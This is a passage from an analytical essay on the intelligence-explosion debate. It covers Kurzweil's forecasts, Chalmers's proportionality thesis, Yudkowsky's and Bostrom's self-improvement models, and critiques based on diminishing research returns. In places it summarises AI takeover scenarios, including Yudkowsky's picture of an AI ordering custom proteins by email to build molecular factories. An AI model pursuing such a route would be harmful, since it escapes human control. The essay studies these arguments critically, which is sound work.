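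*Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011) objects that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the book. One of those arguments, which Kurzweil had also made in 2006, is that the brain's design must fit within the genome, which compresses to only 30 to 100 million bytes. He concluded that the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain, and expected researchers to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years.

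Those twenty years ended in 2026, and neuroscientists are nowhere near that goal, so Allen and Greaves were right about the brain. The genome argument fails because a short recipe can produce something that is hard to understand. But Allen and Greaves were much less right about AI, because developers took the third route and trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, with little help from neuroscience. The code that trains such a network is short, and nobody fully understands the resulting network. Kurzweil's point about short recipes therefore has some force, but as a reason to think that people can build intelligence before they understand it.

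The brake may still apply more generally, since nothing about it is specific to brains. If every field gets harder as it deepens, AI research should too, and its returns would diminish. Whether more capable researchers could overcome this depends on how fast their abilities improve relative to how fast the research gets harder, which neither side had measured.

### Computation, experience and time

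Another common objection is that more computation is not the same as more intelligence. Kurzweil agreed, calling hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and treating the software as a separate problem. A computer that does as many calculations as a brain is not intelligent if it only runs a spreadsheet. His hardware dates are therefore, at best, dates by which human-level AI would be affordable if someone knew how to write the software.

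The objection is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2001, because AI developers have since found that larger networks trained with more computation are usually more capable. However, capability may rise far more slowly than computation.

Modis added that people would stop wanting more computing power long before it reached the levels Kurzweil forecast, just as they stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators. There is no sign of this so far, since spending on AI hardware is still growing very fast.

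Hawkins's main objection was that learning takes time. He argued that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, not just from brain size or algorithms. An intelligent machine, however well designed, would have to learn each field as a person does. If so, it could not quickly become extremely intelligent merely by rewriting its software.

Kurzweil's essay contains a partial answer. His company had spent years teaching one computer to recognise speech, but any other computer could then download the result in seconds. The reply in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* goes further and suggests that a superintelligent machine could learn from billions of copies of itself at once, all sharing what they find.

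Copying removes most of the work of teaching the second machine, and running copies in parallel speeds up some kinds of learning for the first. A thousand copies that practise programming for a day get nearly three years of practice between them. But they cannot find out in a day how a year-long drug trial will end, or whether a bridge will stand for a decade. Hawkins's objection is therefore strong where learning depends on slow feedback from the outside world, but weak where a computer can generate and check its own exercises, as in mathematics and much of programming. AI research involves both, since checking code is quick but training a large model is slow.

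### Kurzweil's forecasts in 2026

Computing has kept getting cheaper, but the pace has stopped accelerating. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, which means it doubles every 20 or 21 months. Kurzweil's curve predicts growth by a factor of 2.2 a year by 2026, with a doubling time of under eleven months. The curve's rate for 1971 is 1.5, the same as the current estimate. That estimate covers hardware used for AI, while Kurzweil compared many kinds of machines, but the difference probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

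If computing per dollar grows 1.5 times a year, it increases 58-fold in a decade, whereas Kurzweil's formula has it increasing about 4,500-fold between 2026 and 2036. If the slower rate had applied since 2000, $1,000 would now buy about a thousandth of the computing he predicted, and the price of a brain's processing power would not fall to $1,000 until about 2039.

This is a problem for his explanation as well as his dates. In his model, rapidly growing investment should make price-performance improve faster. Investment has grown very rapidly, but price-performance is improving more slowly than it did in the 1990s. No sixth technology has taken over either. Manufacturers now stack some parts of chips in layers, but AI still runs on silicon integrated circuits.

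Kurzweil's predictions about AI have been more accurate than his predictions about hardware. In 2001 he expected computers to read and understand documents by the second decade of the century, and then to work through the world's literature. Language models began to do something like this around the end of that decade. He also expected scanning and copying the brain to lead to human-level AI, but this approach has contributed little, and the microscopic robots he expected to be scanning brains from the inside by 2030 look very unlikely to be ready by then.

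The forecast for 2029 is still open. AI systems already do much of the intellectual work that people do, which makes the date look far more reasonable than it did in 2001. They can't yet do everything that any human being can do, and physical skill is an obvious gap. The forecast for 2045 has 19 years to run. There is no agreed way to measure a billionfold increase in "effective intelligence", so people may disagree about whether it has happened.

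If AI does reach human level by 2029, cheaper computing will be only a small part of the reason. Falling prices account for about a sixth of the doublings in effective computing power that Genewein and colleagues estimate, and higher spending and better algorithms account for the rest. Growth in spending is the least likely of the three to last, because at 2.5 times a year, spending would rise almost a hundredfold every five years.

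## 2010 to 2014: Philosophical arguments that improvement compounds across generations

Between 2010 and 2014, several writers turned from Kurzweil's trends back to Good's loop and tried to work out what would make its gains compound. Chalmers gave the most careful version of the argument, dividing it into premises that critics can reject individually.

### From AI to AI++

In Chalmers's terms, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than any human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades after that, with each stage leading to the next. Each step holds only if there are no "defeaters", his term for anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to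 create other intelligent systems.

Chalmers gives two arguments that human-level AI will arrive. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Both arguments make human-level AI look possible without giving a date. In 2010 Chalmers thought it would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

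The step to AI+ requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because making a copy of a brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expected machine learning to qualify, and so far it has, though much of the improvement has required enormous and expensive increases in computing power.

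Chalmers repeats Good's argument for the step to AI++. The first AI+, which he calls AI1, creates a significantly more intelligent AI2, AI2 creates AI3, and so on. If every machine in the sequence can create the next, the sequence eventually reaches superintelligence.

### The proportionality thesis

Whether every machine can create the next depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people have an intelligence of 100 and the best machine they can design has 110. That machine is 10% more intelligent than they are, so under the thesis it can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, at 121. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, reaching it takes 49 generations with gains of 10%, or 463 with gains of 1%.

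The thesis leaves little room for error. In the table, a designer of intelligence I can build a machine of intelligence 110 × (I/100)^a, where a = 1 means proportionality.

| a | Gain in design ability from 10% more intelligence | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 259 | 11,739 | None |
| 0.99 | 9.9% | 249 | 4,315 | About 1.4 million |
| 0.9 | 9.0% | 186 | 258 | 259 |
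| 0.5 | 4.9% | 121 | 121 | 121 |

If *a* is 0.9, each machine is still a better designer than the one before, but progress stops at about 2.6 times human level. If *a* is 0.99, progress stops at almost 14,000 times human level, so the thesis doesn't have to be exactly true. But reaching 100 times human level requires *a* to be about 0.98 or more, and nobody can measure design ability anywhere near that precisely.

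Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument, but he defends it only briefly. He suggests that 10% gains would, if anything, produce breakthroughs that lead to larger gains. His example is the difference between Alan Turing, who helped to design the computer, and an average person, who designs nothing comparable. The example shows that modest differences between people can have large effects. However, nobody knows how much more intelligent than average Turing was on the relevant scale, and the early computers were not more intelligent than Turing.

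He also points out that the thesis need not hold for all possible minds, only for one type of system over a limited number of generations, say 100. The gains must still be fairly large, since 100 gains of 1% multiply intelligence by only 2.7. Chalmers also concedes that the argument depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. In 2012 he replied to 26 commentaries on the paper and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis. Thorstad later criticised both Chalmers and Bostrom for giving so little support for their growth assumptions.

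Chalmers gives more support to assumption 6, that the quantity growing is intelligence in a sense that matters. He restates the argument without the word "intelligence", using two abilities that he calls G and H. G amplifies itself, as programming ability might, and H is something people care about, such as scientific reasoning. He argues that if H rises with G, an explosion in G produces one in H. But his condition requires only that a large enough G can produce any level of H, which would be true even if H were the logarithm of G. G could then grow exponentially while H grew only linearly.

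### Defeaters

Chalmers thinks defeaters are the most serious obstacle, and that the most likely ones concern motivation. People might decide not to build AI+, governments might ban it, or AI+ might conclude that creating a successor would be against its interests. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the United States would not attempt one, because a ban would only make a foreign power more likely to build AI+ first.

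Chalmers also counts disasters and resource shortages as defeaters. He therefore largely takes assumption 3 for granted, since "absent defeaters" then includes the condition that no other input holds the process back. He adds that energy should last for many generations of AI+ and that money probably would too, but he doesn't discuss experiments. He gives little more support for assumption 4, that generations do not take longer and longer. His sequence from AI1 onwards has no dates, so he gets a timescale by assuming that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. Faster hardware would shorten the thinking in each generation but not necessarily the building or testing.

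On assumption 5, he argues that evolution is unlikely to have stopped just short of the greatest possible intelligence. This is a good reason to expect a ceiling above human level, but it doesn't establish how far above.

### Seven possible bottlenecks

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011) addresses the missing inputs. Loosemore and his co-author, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, start with a machine that understands its own design well enough to work in an AI laboratory. They ask whether anything would stop it from becoming 100 or 1,000 times as intelligent as a human. Most of the possible obstacles they consider come from a list by the futurist Anders Sandberg: economic growth and investment, slow experiments, complex software, scarce hardware, limited bandwidth and the speed of light. They add the possibility that human-level intelligence needs a quantum computer.

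Some of these are easy to answer. Governments and companies would invest heavily in a machine that could do AI research, whatever the state of the economy. Signals in the brain travel so slowly that electronic ones could be 1,000 times faster before the speed of light limited them. If the first machine needed a supercomputer, people could make only a few copies at first, but more as hardware got cheaper.

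The speed of experiments is harder to dismiss as a limit on research. Loosemore and Goertzel observe that companies complain about the cost and scarcity of research staff, but not about how slowly physical processes run. They argue that if a shortage of scientists limits research now, it would be a strange coincidence if the speed of experiments were already limiting it too.

But the two limits don't have to apply at the same time. Suppose waiting for experiments takes up 10% of a research project. Making the researchers think 1,000 times faster would then speed up the whole project only about tenfold. If waiting takes up 1%, the project becomes about 91 times faster. In both cases, managers would complain about a shortage of scientists today and slow experiments later. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that more intelligent researchers would invent quicker experiments. This is surely true to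 some extent, though they admit that nobody knows how much quicker the experiments would be.

Their answer on software depends on the same point. They suggest that if software turns out to be too complex to improve, the machine can develop faster hardware instead. But they also give hardware development as an example of research that might have to wait for slow physical processes.

In the article, Loosemore and Goertzel mainly defend assumption 3, and they do so fairly well for everything except experiments. They start from assumption 1 and do not try to show that each gain would be large enough to produce the next. They would accept even a century-long climb to 1,000 times human level as an explosion of sorts, which makes their conclusion easier to defend but much less dramatic.

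### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated proportionality as a question about investment. He asked how much more intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve its own hardware or algorithms, and what happens when it reinvests that gain.

He illustrates the possibilities with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had produced the same k on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth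 of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on both k and how long each generation takes.

Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which k is below 1 because the returns are logarithmic. If 1,000 units of work produce an improvement of 6.908 units, adding those 6.908 units to the original 1,000 raises the improvement to only 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth gradually. With k far above 1 and fast reinvestment, a single AI could leave everyone else behind.

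His main evidence for a high k is the evolution of the human brain. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he argues that most of the difference in ability comes from better "algorithms" rather than size. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, later stages should have taken much longer. On his rough dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*.

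Yudkowsky also argues from the human brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If additional thinking had been of little use, a mutation that let the brain do the same work with slightly less energy would have led natural selection to keep the saving and shrink the brain. Instead, brains grew as they became more efficient, so extra brain tissue must have become more valuable. Natural selection achieved this without getting any better at designing brains. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI that did get better at designing AI should improve at an accelerating rate.

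Selection for intelligence probably intensified in the later period, which may hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky accepts that selection intensified but argues that returns can't have fallen very far, because much less useful mutations would mostly have disappeared. Even a mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and would take about 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals.

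Culture is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's argument. Humans went to the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but no individual human brain could have done it alone. Much of the human advantage may come from crossing a single threshold, the ability to pass on knowledge through language, which can be crossed only once. Yudkowsky replies that such a young species is unlikely to be 99% of the way across. This is reasonable, but he doesn't estimate how much remains, and the remainder might add far less than the part already crossed.

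The brain evidence supports assumption 2 for the range between chimpanzees and people, but it provides very little support for the range above people, where an intelligence explosion would take place. For assumption 5, he relies on signs that the brain is badly designed for abstract work. For example, most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and neurons fire no more than about 200 times a second.

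Progress in AI has also depended on hardware more than he expected. He thought better algorithms usually contributed more than better hardware, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that additional computing power accounts for slightly more than half of the recent growth in effective computing power. This is a weakness in his treatment of assumption 3, because he expected an AI to make large gains using computers it already had or could quickly rent, without waiting for new chip factories.

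Yudkowsky largely takes assumption 1 for granted. He says much more about assumption 7, imagining an AI that works out how to predict protein structures, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular factories. AI systems have since become very good at predicting protein structures, but this has not led to molecular factories.

### Why past growth may be a poor guide

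The economist Robin Hanson thought history was a better guide than arguments about brains. He counted four transitions to faster growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He inferred from their pattern that after the next one, the world economy would double every week to every month. Psychologists call this an outside view, a forecast based on similar past cases rather than on the details of the present one.

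Yudkowsky objected that in every case since the first humans, the researchers had much the same brains. Farming, printing and computers made people more productive, but none of them let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the way they think. He compared Hanson's approach to a mistake that the economist Robert Lucas identified in 1976, which was to assume that a regular pattern will hold even when its causes change. Economists had observed that inflation and unemployment moved in opposite directions, but when the US central bank accepted higher inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and employers changed their expectations and the relationship shifted.

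Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his chart of computing power continued along the same curve after machines were a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil suggested that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as their designers got more intelligent. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the rates should match. He imagined designers who think a million times faster than people, so that a year of thought takes 31 seconds, and asked whether they would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

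They almost certainly wouldn't, but the example doesn't show how much sooner they would finish. Hanson replied that people can invent new theories about the distant future too easily, and that it is safer to use ideas that have already worked on familiar problems, though his own forecast was hardly cautious. Yudkowsky admits that he had too little data for a numerical forecast. His argument that the old trend need not continue is stronger than Hanson's case against it, but he doesn't establish what would replace the trend.

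### Optimization power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate its best-known formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

The notes for *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's session on the chapter, describe optimization power as the effort applied to making a system smarter and recalcitrance as how hard that is to do. Recalcitrance rises when further effort brings diminishing returns.

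The formula is close to a definition because people can calculate recalcitrance only by dividing effort by the resulting progress. Some pattern of recalcitrance will therefore fit any history. The predictions come from further assumptions about how effort and recalcitrance change. Bostrom works through two cases, writing I for intelligence.

In one, recalcitrance is a constant, k. The AI does all the work on itself, and its optimization power equals its intelligence. This gives

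dI/dt = I/k

so I grows in proportion to e^(t/k), which is exponential growth. It resembles Chalmers's proportionality thesis, with years in place of generations. Intelligence doubles in about 0.69k, and nothing in the formula determines k. Bostrom thought that doubling might take seconds in some scenarios. If k were ten years, it would take about seven years.

The other case begins with people. Suppose that their effort is a constant, c, and that the system nevertheless doubles in capability every 18 months. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, in proportion to 1/I. Adding the system's own effort to theirs gives

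dI/dt = (c + I)I

Once I is much larger than c, this is nearly dI/dt = I², the p = 2 case from the start of the discussion, and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. Bostrom measures time from the crossover, when the system contributes as much as everyone else combined. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and intelligence becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover. As in Solomonoff's model, most of the growth comes at the very end. After a year the system is only 3.8 times as intelligent as at the crossover, and after 17 months about 25 times. It reaches 1,000 times its crossover level only in the final day. Bostrom presents both cases as illustrations and expects physical limits to prevent infinite growth.

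As with Moravec's equations, the singular result depends on how much human effort past progress took. If effort had to grow as fast as capability, recalcitrance was constant, and a self-improving system would grow only exponentially. Yudkowsky says Intel's research investment grew exponentially, but more slowly than the computing power of its chips. If he is right, p for chip design lies between 1 and 2.

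A commenter in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, an online discussion of an attempted refutation of Bostrom, responds to the common objection that recalcitrance will be high by arguing that it would have to rise at least in proportion to intelligence to prevent an explosion. In Bostrom's formula, high but constant recalcitrance slows exponential growth without ending it, whereas recalcitrance that rises in direct proportion to intelligence makes growth linear.

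### Why Bostrom expected low recalcitrance

Bostrom divided possible takeoffs, the transitions from human level to superintelligence, into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes, hours or days). He thought a slow one the least likely, partly because effort would increase as people saw a promising system and then as the system began to contribute. He also had several reasons to think that recalcitrance might be low near human level:

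- Programmers might lack one crucial insight for years. When they found it, an AI could jump from below human level to far above it.
- An AI's general reasoning might improve unnoticed while its specialised parts still gave better answers. Once general reasoning overtook them, performance would rise quickly.
- People exaggerate the difference between a dull person and Einstein, which is tiny on a scale that includes mice. An AI could cross it soon after learning to do anything that looks intelligent.
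- A machine that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read far faster could absorb a huge library within weeks.
- Its owners could buy more computers to run it faster or in more copies, and specially designed chips might add another factor of ten or a hundred.
- If the first human-level machine were an emulated brain, programmers could experiment with its software or scan more talented brains.

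A participant in *Superintelligence 6* noted that the points about general reasoning and Einstein explain why people might overlook progress, rather than why progress would be easy. Any technology could be missing a single insight, but finding it rarely makes such a difference on a large scale. Reading and extra hardware would produce real gains, but developers can use these up, and would probably use them on the way to human-level AI. Another participant answered that a less intelligent system might be unable to read at all, so the gain from reading would still be available. But this doesn't explain why the ability to read would arrive so suddenly.

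Events have mostly supported the sceptics. Developers trained language models on a large part of the public internet long before the models could do research, so a human-level machine will have no large store of unread text to learn from. Hardware is a partial exception, because the computers that train a model can then run a very large number of copies of it.

Bostrom's list mainly supports assumptions 2 and 3, and only for a period around human level. He takes assumption 1 for granted when he sets the AI's optimization power equal to its intelligence, and he offers no measure of either, which leaves assumption 6 open. He also allows that takeoff could be slow if the first human-level machine came from a large project using expensive supercomputers, because nobody could multiply its hardware cheaply, and the leading AI systems of 2026 all come from projects of that kind.

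## 2017 to 2024: Diminishing returns and the other standard reasons for doubt

Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments depended on each generation of AI improving the next by enough to keep the process going, and neither had much evidence that it would. Critics focused on this weakness between 2017 and 2024. Economists measured how much harder research had become, and computer scientists wrote small models in which machines improve themselves without causing an intelligence explosion. Thorstad then combined these and other doubts into a general case against what he calls the singularity hypothesis.

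### What Thorstad denies

The hypothesis Thorstad criticizes has three parts: artificial agents improve their own general intelligence, it grows at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and the growth ends in a discontinuity in human history, after which people's fate depends largely on the machines. He grants that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that AI may come close to human level. Other critics grant less. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, points out that predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on ranking all minds on a single scale.

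Thorstad uses the amount of growth proposed by the hypothesis's defenders, such as Loosemore and Goertzel, who had in mind machines 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a person. Even exponential growth may be too slow to produce such machines. A thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years with a doubling every two years. Most defenders therefore assume faster growth, usually hyperbolic.

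Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim, one so improbable before any specific evidence comes in that it needs unusually strong evidence. Many things grow fast for a while and then slow down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 predicted it would reach infinity by 2026. Growth has since slowed, and the population is now a little over eight billion.

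A reader of *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, replied that economic growth has been hyperbolic over the long run, so expecting the pattern to continue is not extraordinary. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks growth never accelerates, but it is weaker against the population example, since population also accelerated for a very long time before it slowed.

Another reader asked why the growth has to be sustained, when a few days of it might be enough. Thorstad answered that a short burst would be like population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a discontinuity. The reader thought the discontinuity would come when people stopped being the most intelligent agents, however long the growth lasted. Thorstad's definition makes the hypothesis easier to reject. If AI made AI research ten times faster for two years and progress then levelled off, his hypothesis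 might well be false, but most people would still call it an intelligence explosion.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

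His main evidence comes from a study by four economists, which appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as

research productivity = percentage growth rate / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of men with a college degree. Without this step, research would seem to become less productive whenever researchers got a pay rise. The method also gives less weight to less talented researchers, who tend to earn less. Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth every year.

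Computer chips are the clearest test. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, a steady 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers, using patents to estimate how much of a conglomerate's research concerned semiconductors. Effective research rose 18-fold by 2014, but the number of transistors on a chip grew no faster, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year.

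The size of the fall in chip research productivity depends on which research is counted. The most conservative measure gives a factor of 8 and the broadest gives 26. Intel's figures alone give 347, which is misleading because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the ideas. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues consider halving the growth rate of research effort, an adjustment they call extreme. Even then, productivity would have fallen about fourfold.

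Farming is a useful comparison because, as Clancy notes in a review of the study, an ear of corn is much the same product as it was fifty years ago. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have doubled since 1969. According to Chicago Booth, this took almost 24 times as many researchers for corn and soybeans, and six to ten times as many for cotton and wheat. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* reports that crop research productivity fell by 4 to 6% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that productivity fell at a similar rate in research that reduces deaths from cancer and heart disease, though the NBER digest describes the medical results as more mixed. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the companies they studied.

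Every field could run out of new ideas without the economy slowing down, if people kept opening new fields, as they did with steam, electricity and semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues therefore did the same calculation for the whole US economy. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold while productivity growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes their conclusion that research productivity "falls in half every 13 years". This means the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up that reached a similar result outside the United States.

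Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. If a fixed team added the same number of transistors to a chip every year, its research productivity would fall by this measure even though its annual output had not changed. Bloom and colleagues suggest that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They found that it was getting harder in nearly every case they examined, at least for a fixed number of researchers. But in an intelligence explosion, the number or ability of the researchers would also grow.

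### From an explosion to slow growth

The computer scientist Aaron Roth used a toy model to show what diminishing returns do to self-improvement. Intelligence, I, depends on the total amount of research done so far, R, and the speed of research equals intelligence. If I = R, intelligence grows exponentially. If returns diminish, so that I = R^(1−ε) for some ε between 0 and 1, the solution is

I = (1 + εt)^((1−ε)/ε)

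All the cases in the table start with an intelligence of 1.

| Intelligence as a function of research | Kind of growth | After 10 units of time | After 100 units of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Exponential | 22,026 | 2.7 × 10^43 |
| R^0.9 | Ninth power of time | 512 | 2.4 billion |
| R^(2/3) | Quadratic | 19 | 1,179 |
| R^(1/2) | Linear | 6 | 51 |
| R^(1/3) | Square root of time | 2.8 | 8.2 |

In this model, even slightly diminishing returns rule out exponential growth. Roth concluded that an exponential explosion requires AI design to be one of the rare tasks whose returns don't diminish at all. Growth can still be enormous without being exponential, as in the second row, where intelligence increases more than two billionfold.

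Roth also tried a logarithm, I = log R, in which case intelligence would take about 370 billion units of time to reach 30. Felten's model for Princeton CITP, in which intelligence grows at a speed proportional to its own logarithm, uses the same equation but calls a different quantity "intelligence". After a million units of time, Felten's intelligence is about 15 million and Roth's is the logarithm of that, less than 17. Based on his knowledge of computational complexity, Felten found it "very plausible" that designing machines has such steeply diminishing returns, but he accepted that nobody could be sure.

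Roth thought that the technology of the time was nowhere near superintelligence, and joked that computers weren't even good at recommending products. That description is now badly out of date, but the mathematics doesn't depend on it.

Neither model lets the number of machines grow. Even if every doubling of capability makes the next one twice as hard, growth stays exponential as long as the workforce doubles too, and it speeds up if the workforce quadruples. A reader of *Summary* likewise objected that the research output of AI systems could grow faster than the difficulty of improving them. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the Bloom study, agrees that ideas get harder to find but argues that this alone doesn't imply stagnation.

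Thorstad accepts that AI researchers would have some advantages, such as mastering a large body of existing knowledge, but replies that running out of easy ideas is "a feature of problems, not agents". He is right, and a larger workforce would use up the easy ideas sooner. But whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on how fast the difficulty rises compared with the workforce's output, and this varies enormously across the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied.

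Chips improved by a factor of about three million while the difficulty of doubling their density rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore took about 1.14 times as much research as the one before. If researchers ran on the chips they design, this rise in difficulty would extend the total time for infinitely many doublings from four years to only 4.7.

Corn is at the other extreme, since a single doubling of yields made further progress about 24 times harder. If AI research were like that, and each doubling of capability doubled the speed of research, then after a doubling that took two years, the next would take 24 years and the one after that 288. Forecasters have since tried to measure where AI research falls between these cases.

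### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The chip calculation assumes that faster thinking speeds up every part of research equally, which Thorstad doubts. If a tenth of research time goes to steps that can't be sped up, such as waiting for experiments, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. He thinks some widely used algorithms may already be near their best possible performance. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, and people can't make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

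The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, had made a similar argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In an interview on the AI Podcast, he agrees that recursive self-improvement is real but says it typically doesn't cause an explosion, because "no system exists in isolation" and improving one part of a system turns another into the bottleneck.

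Thorstad writes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but his example shows only that it would limit the speed. A tenfold speedup, for instance, could still be sustained. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so making ten years of progress in one year would multiply it by about 59,000. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong argument against a takeoff within hours or days, but a much weaker one against very fast progress over a few years. A bottleneck that could not be relaxed at all, such as a fixed supply of computers, might be more restrictive, depending on how heavily progress relies on larger experiments.

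Thorstad again uses Moore's law to illustrate physical limits. The best transistors he describes are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser circuits are harder to keep cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He cites experts who expected Moore's law to end during the 2020s or thought it already had. AI developers have made up for slower progress in chips by buying far more of them, which only postpones the problem.

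Physical limits would eventually end an intelligence explosion, but the limits of today's chips are a poor guide to when. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on far less power than AI data centres use. Physics may also allow much more intelligence for the same power, but nobody knows how hard such machines would be to build.

### Exponential resources and linear results

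Thorstad's last reason for doubt is that capability rises more slowly than the resources put into it. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. He also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

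The chess and Go results are weak evidence of diminishing returns, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Weather forecasting supports Thorstad's argument better. Forecasts have gained about one day of useful range per decade despite huge increases in computing power, and days are the unit that matters to people planning a harvest or an evacuation. Small measurement errors grow rapidly, so each extra day is much harder to predict than the last.

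Thorstad challenged defenders of the hypothesis to find a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth, and said that nobody had. There is now at least one candidate, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It has grown roughly exponentially for several years. Thorstad could reply that a task twice as long doesn't need twice the intelligence, and there is no agreed way to determine whether it does.

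He also discusses scaling laws, which relate the resources used to train a model to its errors in predicting text or other data. Errors fall as a power of the resources, so each tenfold increase in computing removes about the same percentage of the remaining error. These are diminishing returns, but prediction error is a poor guide to usefulness, since small reductions have accompanied large gains in what language models can do.

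Chollet extends the argument to science as a whole. The number of scientists and papers has grown exponentially, but in his view scientific progress has been roughly linear. In the 2017 essay, for example, he judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. In the AI Podcast interview, he rejects the number of papers as a measure of progress because it depends on how many people are doing science, so it measures the resources science consumes.

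Historians might disagree with Chollet about physics, and significance is hard to measure. Even if he is right, progress could still speed up greatly. Exponential inputs produce linear progress when progress depends on the logarithm of total effort. The speed of progress is then proportional to the exponential growth rate of that effort. US research effort has grown by 4.3% a year since the 1930s. If AI let it double every year instead, scientific progress would still be linear, but it would settle at about 16 times its present speed for as long as the doubling continued.

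### Intelligence and its environment

Chollet's more fundamental objection is that intelligence is always part of a larger system. He thinks believers in an explosion imagine "a brain in a jar" that can become more and more intelligent whatever its situation. He suggests that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and says that children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human abilities. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that all intelligence is specialised for particular problems, so general intelligence doesn't exist.

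In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers that the real world is far more orderly than the average of all possible worlds. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the organisation he founded.) His example is a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, a rule known as Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of another head as

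(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives a probability of heads of about two-thirds. Someone who knows in advance that the coin lands heads 73% of the time will predict better at first, but the rule catches up within a couple of hundred tosses and also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still and can notice when heads and tails alternate, whereas the rule uses only the number of each. All of these methods help only because the world has patterns.

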